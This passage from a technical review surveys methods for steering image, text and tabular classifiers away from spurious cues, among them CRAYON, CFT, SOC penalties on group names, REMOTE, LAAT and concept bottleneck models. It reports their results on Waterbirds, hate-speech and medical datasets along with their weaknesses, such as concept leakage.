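After a yes, the classifier should keep looking where it looked before, and after a no, it should look somewhere else, though the answer doesn't specify where. Suppose M was 1 on a lake, 0.2 on a duck and 0 on the sky. After a no, a new map entirely on the lake has a penalty of 1, one on the duck 0.2, and one on the sky 0, so minimizing the no-term alone would move the map to the sky rather than the duck.

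The experiments fit this analysis. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-95% was 72.3% with both terms, 67.4% with only the yes-term, and 46.6% with only the no-term. Further training with neither term gave 22.5%.

A variant of CRAYON uses human judgments of the 2,048 units in the network's second-to-last layer. People see the image patches that activate a unit most strongly and say whether the patches show the bird. The researchers then remove the units with mostly negative answers, 1,034 of them on Waterbirds, and retrain the last layer. The table compares both variants with methods that received more detailed annotations. In Biased CelebA, the task is to recognize a smile and the spurious cue is hair color. The last column gives accuracy on objects from nine ImageNet categories pasted onto backgrounds from random classes.

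| Accuracy, % | Waterbirds-95%, worst group | Biased CelebA, worst group | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 28.4 | 32.6 | 78.3 |
| Answers about maps | 72.3 | 83.3 | 80.9 |
| Answers about units | 69.0 | 69.5 | 78.6 |
| Both kinds of answer | 76.0 | 84.4 | 81.7 |
| Exact masks, gradient penalty | 54.0 | 42.2 | 80.1 |
| Bounding boxes | 66.4 | 33.3 | 80.8 |

Surprisingly, yes-or-no answers worked better than exact masks. Lee and colleagues suggest that binary masks are a poor target for a map with continuous values, whereas CRAYON compares one Grad-CAM map with another. The methods also use different losses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the type of annotation. Lee and colleagues' original classifier scored far below the 73.1% that Petryk and colleagues got from ordinary training, so CRAYON's final 76.0% is less impressive than its gain of 48 points.

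The answers take little effort to collect and reuse. Worst-group accuracy was already 69.7% with answers for about 500 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images. The maps and answers collected for one ResNet-50 also raised the worst-group accuracy of ConvNeXt, a different type of network, from 66.2% to 76.7%.

CRAYON and LVLM-VA use different judges for similar questions, and a vision-language model could probably answer CRAYON's question about birds too. They differ mainly in how much information each answer contains. CRAYON accepts or rejects a whole map, so a highlight split between a bird and a lake is hard to judge. LVLM-VA can keep the bird region and reject the lake region.

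### When a listed concept is a spurious cue

The three methods make different assumptions about what people and models can do. CRAYON assumes that people can recognize the object in a picture, which is a safe assumption for birds but not for knee X-rays. In LVLM-VA, the expert supplies the knowledge of the disease, so the vision-language model only has to match a description to parts of an image. Koebler and colleagues note that this can still fail, because some experts recognize a condition by intuition and can't easily describe it.

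CFT depends most on the language model, which must accurately describe what members of each class look like. Elisha and colleagues warn that its lists may be imprecise or incomplete for medical and satellite images, and they recommend lists from experts for those images. The language model also has no information about which cues are misleading in a particular dataset. It may generate the correct description that ducks are usually seen on water, even though a developer may want the classifier to ignore that association.

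Elisha and colleagues mention "water" as useful evidence for a duck and "branch" for a lorikeet. Asking what is commonly seen around a class invites such answers. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the same three kinds of question and reproduces the sample answers given to the language model. For a tench, a freshwater fish, the sample answers about surroundings include a pond, a net, a rod, a hook and bait.

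CFT's filter won't reliably remove these concepts. It keeps concepts that Grounded SAM finds often, so it will keep water if water appears in most duck photographs, and it may remove webbed feet because they are usually hidden. The overlap criterion doesn't help much either, because its formula combines all the concepts of a class before comparing them with the object. Suppose a duck fills 30 patches, its listed parts cover all of it, and water fills another 80. The combined region's overlap with the duck is 30/110, or 27%, which is above the 20% threshold.

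Once "water" is in the mask, CFT rewards the classifier for using it. In the same picture, a classifier with a relevance of 1 on the duck and 0.01 on the water has an L_concept of 3.35. Swapping the two relevance values lowers L_concept to 1.26, because the water covers more patches. L_non-concept is the same in both cases, so the alignment loss would push the classifier toward the shortcut.

The gains on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet suggest that this doesn't happen often enough to cancel the benefit on average, but they don't rule it out for individual classes, such as ducks. A direct check would compare accuracy on ducks away from water before and after fine-tuning, once with "water" in the list and once without it.

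The same mistake does less damage in LVLM-VA. If the expert's description mentions water, or the Critic associates ducks with it, the Critic may approve the region that shows the lake. The gradient penalty then doesn't apply to that region, so the shortcut remains but isn't strengthened. For Waterbirds, CRAYON avoids the problem by asking whether the highlight is on the bird, not whether it is useful for recognizing one. A vaguer question could bring the problem back. A wrong yes would be worse than a wrong no, because CRAYON would then train the classifier to keep attending to the lake.

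For CFT, the simplest remedy is to ask only about the object. Oikarinen and colleagues did this for a dataset of bird species by using only the question about important features. *Rounded or Streamlined Head?* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) defines each concept as a part with an attribute. Its prompt asks for an object's visible parts, and the sample answer for a bird lists the body, head, neck, beak, tail, wing, leg and eye.

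CFT could also check each concept separately by measuring how much of its outlined area lies inside the object. A beak would score close to 100% and a lake close to zero. Filtering out low-scoring concepts would remove legitimate context along with spurious cues, so a developer who wants the classifier to use the lake would have to add "water" back by hand.

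## Written constraints on text and tabular classifiers

A text classifier receives words instead of pixels, so an instruction that names a word identifies the part of the input it applies to without anyone having to outline it. But a word's relevance depends on its context. The name of an ethnic group can be incidental in one sentence and central to an insult in the next, whereas water is irrelevant to a bird's species in every Waterbirds image.

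Words are also discrete. A network represents each word as a vector, and the small changes that an input gradient describes usually produce vectors that match no word. Researchers can instead delete a word or swap it for another and see how the output changes.

### Group names in hate-speech classifiers

Hate-speech classifiers often flag harmless sentences just because they mention a group. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) collected 25 group names, such as "muslim" and "black", from the most heavily weighted words in a linear classifier. They penalized the importance of these words while fine-tuning BERT, a pretrained language model, on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech.

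They measured importance with sampling and occlusion (SOC). This method replaces the words around w with alternatives from a language model, masks w, and averages the resulting drop in the hate score s:

φ(w) = average over sampled contexts of [s(x) − s(x without w)].

Training adds α Σ φ(w)² to the classification loss, summed over the listed words in each post.

The sampling lets the classifier keep using combinations of words. Suppose a group name adds *a* to the hate score, plus *c* if it is next to an insult. Without sampling, the name's importance is *a* in a neutral sentence and *a* + *c* next to an insult, so the penalty pushes both *a* and *c* to zero. With sampling, if 5% of the sampled contexts contain an insult, the importance is *a* + 0.05*c* in every sentence. This is zero when, for example, *a* = −0.2 and *c* = 4, but the name still adds 3.8 to the score next to an insult.

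Kennedy and colleagues counted false alarms on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that mention the listed groups, assuming that none were hate speech.

| Method | F1 on Gab, % | Accuracy on news, % |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 67.9 | 77.8 |
| Listed words removed | 63.4 | 89.8 |
| Penalty without sampling, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 89.4 |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2 |
| SOC penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 | 90.1 |

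The stronger SOC penalty prevented about as many false alarms as removing the words, and F1 was 3 points higher because the classifier missed less hate speech. The differences are modest relative to the standard deviations, which were roughly 1 to 5 points over ten runs. On a second dataset, from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, F1 stayed near 55% and accuracy on news rose from 92.3% to 95.4%.

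### From a written explanation to a rule

A word list applies the same constraint wherever a word occurs. In *Refining Language Models with Compositional Explanations*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2021) let annotators add conditions for when a constraint applies. Their method, REMOTE, adapts a trained classifier to a new kind of text without the original training data.

One example is a post that calls Sweden a failure, which the classifier wrongly labels as not hateful. The annotator labels the post as hateful and then looks at a heat map of the classifier's explanation, which shows that "Sweden" counts too much toward hate and "failure" too little. The annotator describes this pattern and the correction in short statements equivalent to these: X is "Sweden"; Y is "failure"; Y modifies X; the score of X should go down and the score of Y should go up.

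A parser turns the statements into a logical rule. It uses a dictionary that maps 301 expressions, such as "directly after", to 83 predicates, which 25 functions carry out. In simplified notation, the rule is

if word(X, "Sweden") and word(Y, "failure") and modifies(Y, X), then lower X and raise Y.

The researchers run each rule on the post it came from and discard rules that don't match. The parser handled about 85% of the explanations correctly at first, and all of them after the researchers extended the dictionary. It handled 92.2% of 116 new explanations correctly. Annotators wrote in a form with slots and menus, so these figures don't show how well the parser would handle free prose.

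The next step looks for other posts with the same pattern. Strict matching requires the same word or one of the same type, such as another named entity of that kind. Soft matching also accepts words with similar BERT vectors and relations that hold only approximately. If the rule allows two words to be d₀ steps apart in the sentence's grammatical tree and they are d steps apart, with d greater than d₀, the relation scores

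z = max(0, 1 − ¼ [(d − d₀)/(d₀ + 1)]²).

Two conditions with scores z₁ and z₂ have a combined score of max(0, z₁ + z₂ − 1). Suppose another post calls Sweden a disaster. "Sweden" matches exactly and scores 1, "disaster" scores 0.9 as a substitute for "failure", and the relation between the two words scores 0.75 because they are 3 steps apart instead of 1. Combining the three scores gives 0.65 for the whole match. Yao and colleagues set the threshold at 0.55 in one hate-speech experiment and 0.7 in the other, so only the first would keep this post.

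In a matched post, each word named in the advice gets a target t for its importance, which is 0 if the score should go down and 1 if it should go up. Training adds the penalty

Σ (φ(p) − t)².

If "Sweden" has an importance of 0.6 and "disaster" 0.1, the penalty is 0.36 + 0.81 = 1.17. The target of 1 for "disaster" is a convention. Annotators can also set a target for the interaction of two phrases, which is the importance of one minus its importance when the other is masked. If "disaster" has an importance of 0.5 next to "Sweden" and 0.1 when "Sweden" is masked, the interaction is 0.4.

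REMOTE also assigns the annotator's label, "hateful", to the matched post for use in the ordinary classification loss, so the method produces new labels as well as constraints.

### Transfer results and annotation cost

Yao and colleagues ran three transfer experiments. Two adapted hate-speech classifiers to Gab, one from Stormfront and the other from HatEval, a set of tweets. The third adapted a sentiment classifier from Amazon music reviews to SST-2, a standard sentiment dataset. The table gives F1 on the new data for BERT-Base.

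| F1, % | HatEval to Gab | Stormfront to Gab | Amazon to SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 29.5 | 42.1 | 83.5 |
| Hand labels, same annotation time | 41.0 | 45.6 | 86.7 |
| Constraints only | 39.9 | 45.7 | 85.3 |
| Labels from strict matches only | 45.1 | 49.0 | 86.0 |
| Both (REMOTE) | 46.6 | 51.1 | 87.3 |
| All true labels | 51.5 | 52.9 | 92.9 |

REMOTE did better than using the same annotation time for labels alone. But most of its improvement came from labels from matched posts, and adding the constraints to them raised F1 by only 1.3 to 2.1 points. The constraints helped more when they were the only information from the annotators. Targets for single words were more useful than targets for interactions, although using both worked best.

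Collecting the explanations took little time. For HatEval to Gab, annotators spent 80 minutes reading 212 posts and writing 34 explanations, which soft matching extended to 370 posts. The Stormfront experiment took 94 minutes and produced 40 explanations and 278 matches, while the sentiment experiment took 15 minutes and produced 29 explanations and 1,737 matches. Other annotators also had to check each explanation. The inherited labels were much more accurate for sentiment (92%) than for hate speech (66% to 69%).

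These times exclude labeling the validation data from the new domain, which all the methods used to choose settings and decide when to stop training. For Gab this meant 2,766 posts, which would take about nine hours to label at the annotators' average of 12 seconds each, so a developer with only 80 minutes could not reproduce the procedure.

The constraints have a clearer effect on bias. Yao and colleagues tested the hate-speech classifiers on 77,000 template sentences that mention different groups, then added up the differences between each group's false positive rate and the overall rate. Constraints alone lowered this total for all four types of network in both experiments, for example from 124 to 56 for BERT-Large adapted from HatEval. Adding the inherited labels raised the total above its original level in three of the eight cases. The constraints therefore reduced the classifiers' sensitivity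 to group names more reliably than the labels did, although the labels contributed most of the accuracy.

### Later work on text

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested penalties on words for race, gender and religion with many attribution methods. They also replaced the words for one group with those for another and measured how much the prediction changed. Replacing words this way directly applies the interventional definition of a decision rule, and is much easier than making the equivalent change to a photograph.

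The penalties consistently reduced group differences in how often BERT missed toxic comments. They also made its predictions less sensitive to swaps of racial terms, usually with little loss of accuracy. Wang and colleagues chose the penalty strength using a score that combines accuracy and fairness. They think this explains why an earlier study that tuned for accuracy alone had worse results.

After this training, attention weights became much less informative for detecting biased predictions, especially when the penalty had acted on attention. Deletion and the size of the input gradient remained useful. Measuring the effect of word swaps on validation examples was a better way to choose the fairest of several models than looking for low average importance for group names, which was not reliable.

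Since swaps are easy to make, a developer can also add the swapped sentences to the training data. This lowered the average change in BERT's predictions under racial swaps from 3.2 to 0.5 percentage points. However, it raised the measure of group differences in missed toxic comments from 10.0 to 18.5, so it doesn't replace the penalties on every measure.

Other recent methods train on words that people marked as reasons for a label. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) pulls attention weights toward the marked words and reports explanations 2.4 times better than its baselines, with competitive fairness. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, add an output that predicts the marked words and discourage the network from encoding which group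 a post is about. Agreement with people's marks improved and became more equal across groups. This agreement measures whether an explanation looks plausible, which Talukdar and colleagues distinguish from whether it is faithful. The classification output doesn't have to use the words that the added output predicts.

*UNMASK* (2026) found that classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another relied on word overlap between the two. Removing an overlap of more than two words lowered the probability of "follows" by 15 percentage points on average. A word list can't express this shortcut, because any word can be part of the overlap. A rule language like REMOTE's could describe it if someone added a suitable predicate, but the classifier also needs the overlapping words for their meaning.

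What models learn from detailed annotations may not carry over to new combinations of words either. In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues trained models on labeled phrases, such as "artists" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanizing comparison. The models still had trouble separating the labels' meaning from the surrounding context.

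### Language-model scores for tables

In a table, each column has a fixed meaning, so one description can apply to every row. *Large Language Models as Attribution Regularizers for Efficient Model Training* (Vukadin, Šilić and Delač, 2025) introduces LAAT, a method that asks a language model how each feature should affect the answer. The language model receives a description of the task and of every feature, but no rows of data. It reasons in writing and then assigns each feature an integer from −10 to 10. LAAT averages five such estimates to get a vector s.

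A small classifier then learns from the data while a penalty pulls its input gradient g toward s:

L = (1/n) Σᵢ [ cross-entropy(xᵢ, yᵢ) + γ · MSE( g(xᵢ)/‖g(xᵢ)‖, s/‖s‖ ) ].

MSE is the mean squared difference over the features. Because both vectors have length 1, it equals (2 − 2 cos θ)/N for N features, where θ is the angle between the vectors. The penalty therefore constrains the relative influence of the features but not the overall size of the gradient.

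Unlike a mask, the scores have signs. In the pneumonia example, a mask could only train the classifier to ignore asthma. A positive score would indicate that asthma raises the risk, and the penalty would counteract the misleading negative relationship in the data.

For logistic regression, the gradient of the predicted probability p with respect to the input is p(1 − p)w, where w contains the model's weights, so the normalized gradient is w/‖w‖ for every row. The constraint therefore acts directly on the decision rule, and the gap between explanation and behavior found in deep networks largely disappears. With a strong penalty, the language model's scores almost determine the direction of w, and the data mainly determine its length and the threshold.

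The few-shot results fit this description. Vukadin and colleagues used ten datasets, mostly medical or financial, and measured ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 50%. The table shows averages over the datasets. TabPFN is a network pretrained on synthetic tables, and FeatLLM has a language model write rules that create new features. FeatLLM and LAAT both use Gemini 2.0 Flash in this comparison.

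| Mean ROC AUC, % | 1 example per class | 5 per class | 10 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 54.7 | 65.3 | 69.5 |
| TabPFN | 58.8 | 67.0 | 72.1 |
| FeatLLM | 67.8 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| Logistic regression with LAAT | 72.1 | 76.2 | 76.8 |

LAAT with one example per class performed about as well as TabPFN with ten. Going from five to ten examples added less than a point, so most of the performance probably comes from the scores. A linear model that used the scores as its weights would test this, but the baselines don't include one.

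LAAT's reliance on the scores also protects it from biased data. Vukadin and colleagues removed certain cases from the training sets of seven medical datasets and tested on the original distribution. The table gives ROC AUC for five of the datasets, again with logistic regression and Gemini's scores.

| Dataset | Cases removed from training | Ordinary, % | LAAT, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes survey | Women with diabetes, men without | 62.2 | 79.0 |
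| Contraceptive use | Working non-users, non-working users | 57.3 | 66.6 |
| Breast cancer recurrence | Recurrences under age 50 | 54.3 | 71.1 |
| Liver disease | Men with the disease | 60.4 | 71.4 |
| Body fat | Under 50 with above-average fat | 84.5 | 83.4 |

The first two are the tabular equivalent of Waterbirds-100%, because one column predicts the label perfectly in training. On the diabetes survey, TabPFN fell to 50.1%, while LAAT did about as well as it had with ten unbiased examples per class. On body fat, LAAT improved a small neural network from 81.1% to 91.0% but didn't help logistic regression, where its results varied widely between runs. The comparison doesn't include the simplest remedy, deleting the misleading column, though that would also discard any real relationship, such as a modest effect of sex on diabetes risk.

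### When the scores are wrong

Vukadin and colleagues mixed the scores with random ones:

s′ = (1 − ε)s + ε · noise.

Performance fell as ε increased, but LAAT still outperformed ordinary training up to ε = 0.6. The test is milder than that value suggests. If the original scores and the noise are unrelated and about equally large, the cosine between s and s′ at ε = 0.6 is 0.4/√(0.4² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.55, so s′ still points in roughly the right direction. Random errors also tend to cancel across features, unlike a language model's error about an important feature.

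The few-shot results contain more realistic errors. In predicting bank customers' decisions, logistic regression with ten examples per class scored 66.7%. LAAT raised this to 86.0% with Gemini's scores but lowered it to 64.7% with scores from Llama 3.3 70B. On electricity prices, LAAT reached 68.4% with Gemini's scores and 74.1% with GPT-4o-mini's, compared with 72.6% for ordinary logistic regression. A penalty strong enough to override misleading data also overrides informative data, and increasing the examples from five to ten per class did not correct these errors. LAAT's result fell from 65.6% to 64.7% with Llama's scores on the bank task, and rose only from 68.3% to 68.4% with Gemini's scores on electricity prices.

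Vukadin and colleagues used γ = 100 throughout. This was near the best value in their tests, and performance dropped substantially above 250. A developer with more data could lower γ, but would need trustworthy validation examples to know how far. The scores are easy to inspect, and an expert could correct them before training. This is harder with *Latte* (2025), which also gives a language model written descriptions of the task and features, but trains the small model with the language model's hidden states, which people can't read.

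### Exceptions to a global weight

LAAT gives every row the same target. If a network's normalized gradient equals s/‖s‖ everywhere, its output depends on the input only through the weighted sum s · x, so the network has little advantage over logistic regression. With five examples per class and Gemini's scores, both models reached 90.2% on body fat and 79.8% on one of the diabetes datasets.

Such a model can't represent a feature whose effect changes direction. For example, unusually low and high body temperatures can both be dangerous, so the gradient should be negative at low temperatures and positive at high ones. It also can't represent an exception such as "asthma raises the risk unless the patient receives intensive care." REMOTE can express conditions like this for text because each rule applies only to the examples it matches.

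A developer can avoid some of these limits by changing the columns. LAAT scores each category of a categorical feature separately, so dividing temperature into low, normal and high would let both extremes raise the risk. An extra column for "asthma without intensive care" would handle the other case. But someone has to think of each exception before training, and a language model given only the existing column descriptions cannot add it through the scores.

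## Deleting named concepts from a concept bottleneck model

The concept scores in a concept bottleneck model give photographs the equivalent of a table's named columns, so a developer can delete a misleading one by name. For example, a developer who doesn't want the classifier to use water can set the weight of "water" to zero. Nobody has to mark a region of the image, so in principle this also works for a cue on the object itself, such as the color of a bird's wings.

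### Building the bottleneck from words

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) trained the scores to match human-specified concepts, which required concept labels for the training images. Label-free CBM (Oikarinen and colleagues) and LaBo (*Language in a Bottle*, 2022) avoid this labeling by asking a language model to list concepts for each class. LaBo's concepts for a badger include black-and-white striped fur, and its concepts for a hammer include being used to pound on surfaces, which a photograph rarely shows.

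The next step turns the list into scores. If z is the vector of d features that an image network computes, the scores for k concepts are

c = W_c z,

where each row of W_c is a direction in feature space that stands for one concept. In LaBo, that direction is CLIP's vector for the concept's text. Label-free CBM works with any image network, because it trains W_c to imitate the scores that CLIP would give.

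A final linear layer computes the class scores W_F c + b. Its training loss is the cross-entropy plus

λ [α Σ|w| + ½(1 − α) Σw²],

summed over the weights in W_F. The absolute values push many weights to exactly zero, so a person can read the remaining ones as a short list of reasons for each class.

Newer methods start from concepts the network has already learned. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's features. This network rebuilds the features from a large set of units, only a few of which are active for any one image. The method then names each unit with one of the 20,000 most common English words.

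*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) extended this idea to other image networks with a method called M-CBM. GPT-4.1 compares pictures that activate a unit with pictures that don't, and proposes a name for the concept. It then marks the concept as present or absent in about 1,000 images, and these labels are used to train the scoring layer. On CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, M-CBM reached 73.7% accuracy when an average of five concepts explained at least 95% of a class score. Under the same limit, Label-free CBM reached 58.1%. The original network reached 76.7%. Naming and labeling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts used on ImageNet.

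### Deleting a concept without retraining

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) shows how to add a bottleneck to a trained network and then edit it. Each concept has a vector, which comes either from CLIP's text encoder or from a linear classifier that separates pictures with the concept from pictures without it. Fifty pairs of pictures per concept were enough to train the classifier.

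Deletion was tested in ten scenarios from MetaShift. In one of them, every training picture of a table also shows a dog, but no test picture of a table does. Pruning sets the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero. This leaves "table" with less total weight than the other classes, so a second version also rescales the remaining weights. For example, if "dog" has a weight of 3 and "wood" and "legs" have 1 each, pruning reduces the total from 5 to 2, and multiplying the remaining weights by 2.5 restores it to 5.

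In the experiment just described, the researchers knew the cue. They also ran a study in which 30 volunteers, mostly machine learning practitioners and researchers, had to find it. For each of nine scenarios, the volunteers saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which to delete, without seeing accuracy figures. On average, they deleted 3.65 concepts and took 34 seconds per scenario.

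| Test accuracy, % | Known cue | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 65.6 | 62.0 |
| Random concepts deleted | – | 60.4 |
| Chosen concepts deleted | 68.6 | 71.9 |
| Cue deleted, other weights rescaled | 75.0 | – |
| Best deletions according to test data | – | 74.0 |
| Fine-tuned on the test domain | 85.9 | 82.4 |

Deletion with rescaling achieved almost half the gain from fine-tuning, even though it used no data from the test domain. All 30 volunteers improved average accuracy over their nine scenarios, and 8 improved accuracy in every scenario. Deleting the same number of random concepts lowered accuracy, so the improvement depended on which concepts the volunteers chose. However, the user study measured accuracy only on the affected class, so it does not show whether the edits made the model worse at recognizing the others.

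Unlike deletion, fine-tuning can raise the weight of a useful concept that the model had neglected because the presence of a dog was already enough to identify every table.

### How a deleted rule comes back

Retraining after a deletion could teach the model to use those neglected concepts. It could also restore the shortcut under another name. Suppose the evidence for "waterbird" is

2 · water + 1 · webbed feet,

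and the bottleneck also scores "shore", which so far has a weight of zero. In every training picture, the "shore" score is 0.8 times the "water" score. A developer deletes "water" and refits the final layer on the same data. Giving "shore" a weight of 2.5 now restores the old rule exactly, because

2.5 · shore = 2.5 · 0.8 · water = 2 · water.

The weight has moved to another concept and grown by a factor of 1.25. Water no longer appears in the list of reasons, but every prediction is the same as before. The penalty on absolute weights discourages this shift only slightly, since the total weight rises from 3 to 3.5. If the developer deletes "shore" as well, "harbor" or "beach" may take its place.

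There are two different reasons why "shore" might track "water". The concept vectors may overlap. If both have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, then

shore vector = 0.8 · water vector + 0.6 · u,

where u is a direction perpendicular to the water vector. A picture whose features lie entirely along the water vector scores 1 for "water" and 0.8 for "shore", even if it shows open sea. This is concept leakage, meaning that the score of one concept carries information about another. The other possibility is that the scores are accurate and the pictures with water really do show shores. Better scoring could fix the leakage, but it wouldn't remove the correlation in the pictures.

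If "shore" already had some weight before the deletion, part of the shortcut would remain even without refitting. Rescaling would then increase the weight on "shore" along with the weights on the useful concepts.

### Removal followed by targeted retraining

In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) observed this kind of replacement on Waterbirds. The original bottleneck had "forest" and "tree" among its top five concepts for landbirds. After people removed the background concepts and the researchers retrained the final layer as usual, "bamboo", another of the dataset's land backgrounds, was among the top five.

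Their method, CBDebug, uses the deleted concepts to change the training data. It scores every training image for these concepts and treats the scores as estimated background labels. It then gives each image a weight that makes the scores statistically independent of the class. To find the weights, it makes a copy of the data with the class labels shuffled and trains a small classifier to distinguish the copy from the original. If η is the estimated probability that an example comes from the shuffled copy, its weight is

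u = η / (1 − η).

In Waterbirds-95%, for example, 1,113 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds and 3,554 have land backgrounds. Shuffling the labels would put about 1,113 · 3,554 / 4,795 ≈ 825 waterbirds on land, whereas the real data contain 56. With perfect background scores and a perfect classifier, each of those 56 images would get a weight of 825/56 ≈ 14.7, and each image of a waterbird on water would get about 0.27. Like other reweighting methods, this method would not help on Waterbirds-100%.

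CBDebug also alters images with low weights, which are mostly those that fit the shortcut. For a bottleneck with text concepts, it blends the training image (75%) with a picture of a deleted concept (25%) and keeps the class label. For example, a photo of a waterbird on a lake might get a faint overlay of bamboo.

Six computer science graduate students chose the concepts to remove. They worked with a post-hoc bottleneck on CLIP's features and with PIP-Net, whose concepts are image patches instead of words. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

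| Worst-group accuracy, % | Post-hoc, Waterbirds | Post-hoc, MetaShift | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8 | 84.5 | 71.9 | 52.4 |
| Removal only | 13.9 | 73.9 | 74.4 | 55.0 |
| Removal, ordinary retraining | 33.2 | 84.4 | 72.5 | 53.3 |
| Removal, reweighting | 55.6 | 87.3 | 74.2 | 56.1 |
| CBDebug | 51.9 | 89.3 | 79.4 | 57.3 |

Removal alone made the post-hoc bottleneck worse on both datasets. It used only about 10 to 30 concepts, so deleting the background ones left it with few, and nothing rebalanced the classes afterwards. PIP-Net, which had between 100 and 200 concepts, improved slightly. Ordinary retraining recovered some accuracy on Waterbirds, but reweighting produced most of the gain there. CBDebug's altered images helped in the other three columns.

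The post-hoc results on Waterbirds are unstable, with standard deviations of about 15 points for reweighting and 16 for CBDebug. Even after CBDebug, worst-group accuracy was well below the 73.1% that Petryk and colleagues got from an ordinary ResNet-50, although the networks differ. Part of the variation may come from the students who chose which text concepts to remove, since they agreed only 51% of the time on Waterbirds. They agreed 98% of the time about PIP-Net's patches, perhaps because seeing that a patch shows no bird is easier than deciding whether a phrase is relevant.

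A language model can also choose which concepts to remove. With GPT-3.5-turbo judging each concept, CBDebug reached 58.3% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Removal alone lowered worst-group accuracy to 2.5%, close to the 0% of a model that gives every picture the same answer. On CelebA, where gender was the spurious cue for recognizing hair color, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%.

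### Random words as concepts

Deleting a concept by name assumes that its score measures what the name describes. This assumption may not hold, because a classifier often still works when its concepts are replaced with unrelated words. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) compared attributes from GPT-3 with random combinations of one to five English words. The two kinds of concept worked about equally well in large numbers, but the random words did much worse when there were only 64 concepts.

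Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, explained this result mathematically. Suppose a linear classifier on the d image features computes wᵀz + b, and the k rows of W_c are random. A classifier on the concept scores can imitate it if there are weights v with

W_cᵀ v = w,

because then vᵀ(W_c z) = wᵀz for every image. With at least d random concepts, such weights exist except in cases of probability zero. With fewer, the average squared error is at most proportional to 1 − k/d, so half as many concepts as features halves the bound.

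The theorem implies that a bottleneck with 1,000 concepts in general position on 512 features could lose 488 of them and still reproduce any linear rule on the original features, including the shortcut, once its final layer is refitted. A combination of hundreds of unrelated concepts can then replace "water", even if no closely related concept such as "shore" remains.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, found the same weakness in bottlenecks with a trained linear scoring layer. The class scores are W_F W_c z, and the product W_F W_c is a single matrix, so the model can behave like an ordinary linear classifier on the features z. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, such bottlenecks scored over 85% whether the concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law.

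### Fewer concepts, grounded concepts and better scoring

Srivastava and colleagues respond to leakage by limiting how many concepts each class may use. They compared methods at an average of five nonzero weights per class, using image networks other than CLIP. Their method, VLG-CBM, uses an object detector to search for each concept in the training images, and the detections serve as labels to train the scoring layer.

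| Accuracy with five concepts per class, % | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random, untrained scores | 68.9 | 41.5 |
| Label-free CBM | 53.5 | 60.3 |
| VLG-CBM | 75.8 | 73.2 |

The limit made random scores much worse than meaningful ones on ImageNet, but on CUB random scores still beat Label-free CBM by 15 points. The limit applies to each class separately, so each bird species could use its own best five of 512 random directions.

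Limiting the number of concepts helps deletion more directly by making the list of reasons more complete. Without a limit, keeping only the five largest weights per class changed 49% of Label-free CBM's predictions on CUB and 81% of LaBo's. A person who inspects only the main concepts of such a model will miss much of what determines its answers.

De Santis and colleagues found a flaw in how VLG-CBM grounds its concepts in images. The detector looks for a concept only in images of the classes for which the language model listed it. A concept listed for only one species is therefore never marked as present on any other, and learning to score it is nearly the same as learning to recognize that species. With random words as concepts, VLG-CBM came close to the original network's accuracy on CUB using only one or two concepts per prediction. When De Santis and colleagues searched for every concept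 in every image, accuracy fell substantially for both random and real concepts.

This flaw would be serious on Waterbirds. If the labels for "webbed feet" are positive only for waterbirds, and nearly all of those are on water, the scoring layer can learn to detect water and score it as webbed feet. Deleting the "water" concept would not remove that rule. Labeling each image separately reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, since real webbed feet also appear mostly in front of water. People can read the final layer but not how the model scores each concept, and De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that no systematic test shows whether a bottleneck has learned its concepts as intended or through spurious correlations.

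Tapli and colleagues instead put a nonlinear step inside the scoring layer, so that W_F and W_c no longer merge into one matrix. Replacing meaningful concepts with random strings then lowered accuracy on the 100-class dataset by about 25 points, from 85.5% to about 60%, compared with 1% for guessing. The change makes accuracy depend more on the choice of words, but the scores clearly still carry a lot of other information.

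Another option is to reduce each score to yes or no before it reaches the final layer, as in the hard concept bottlenecks that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses. This discards the fine differences in score that can encode extra information. It does not help in the shore example if "water" and "shore" are both yes in the same pictures. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) divides the decision into a tree of m smaller decisions, each with its own concepts. Preserving all the class information with random concepts then takes m times as many concepts as in a flat bottleneck. Two related concepts at the same branch could still replace each other.

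### What leakage scores measure

Researchers can estimate leakage directly if they have correct concept labels. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives the usual formula for concept-task leakage. If cᵢ is the true value of a concept, ĉᵢ its predicted score and y the class, the leakage is

max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)),

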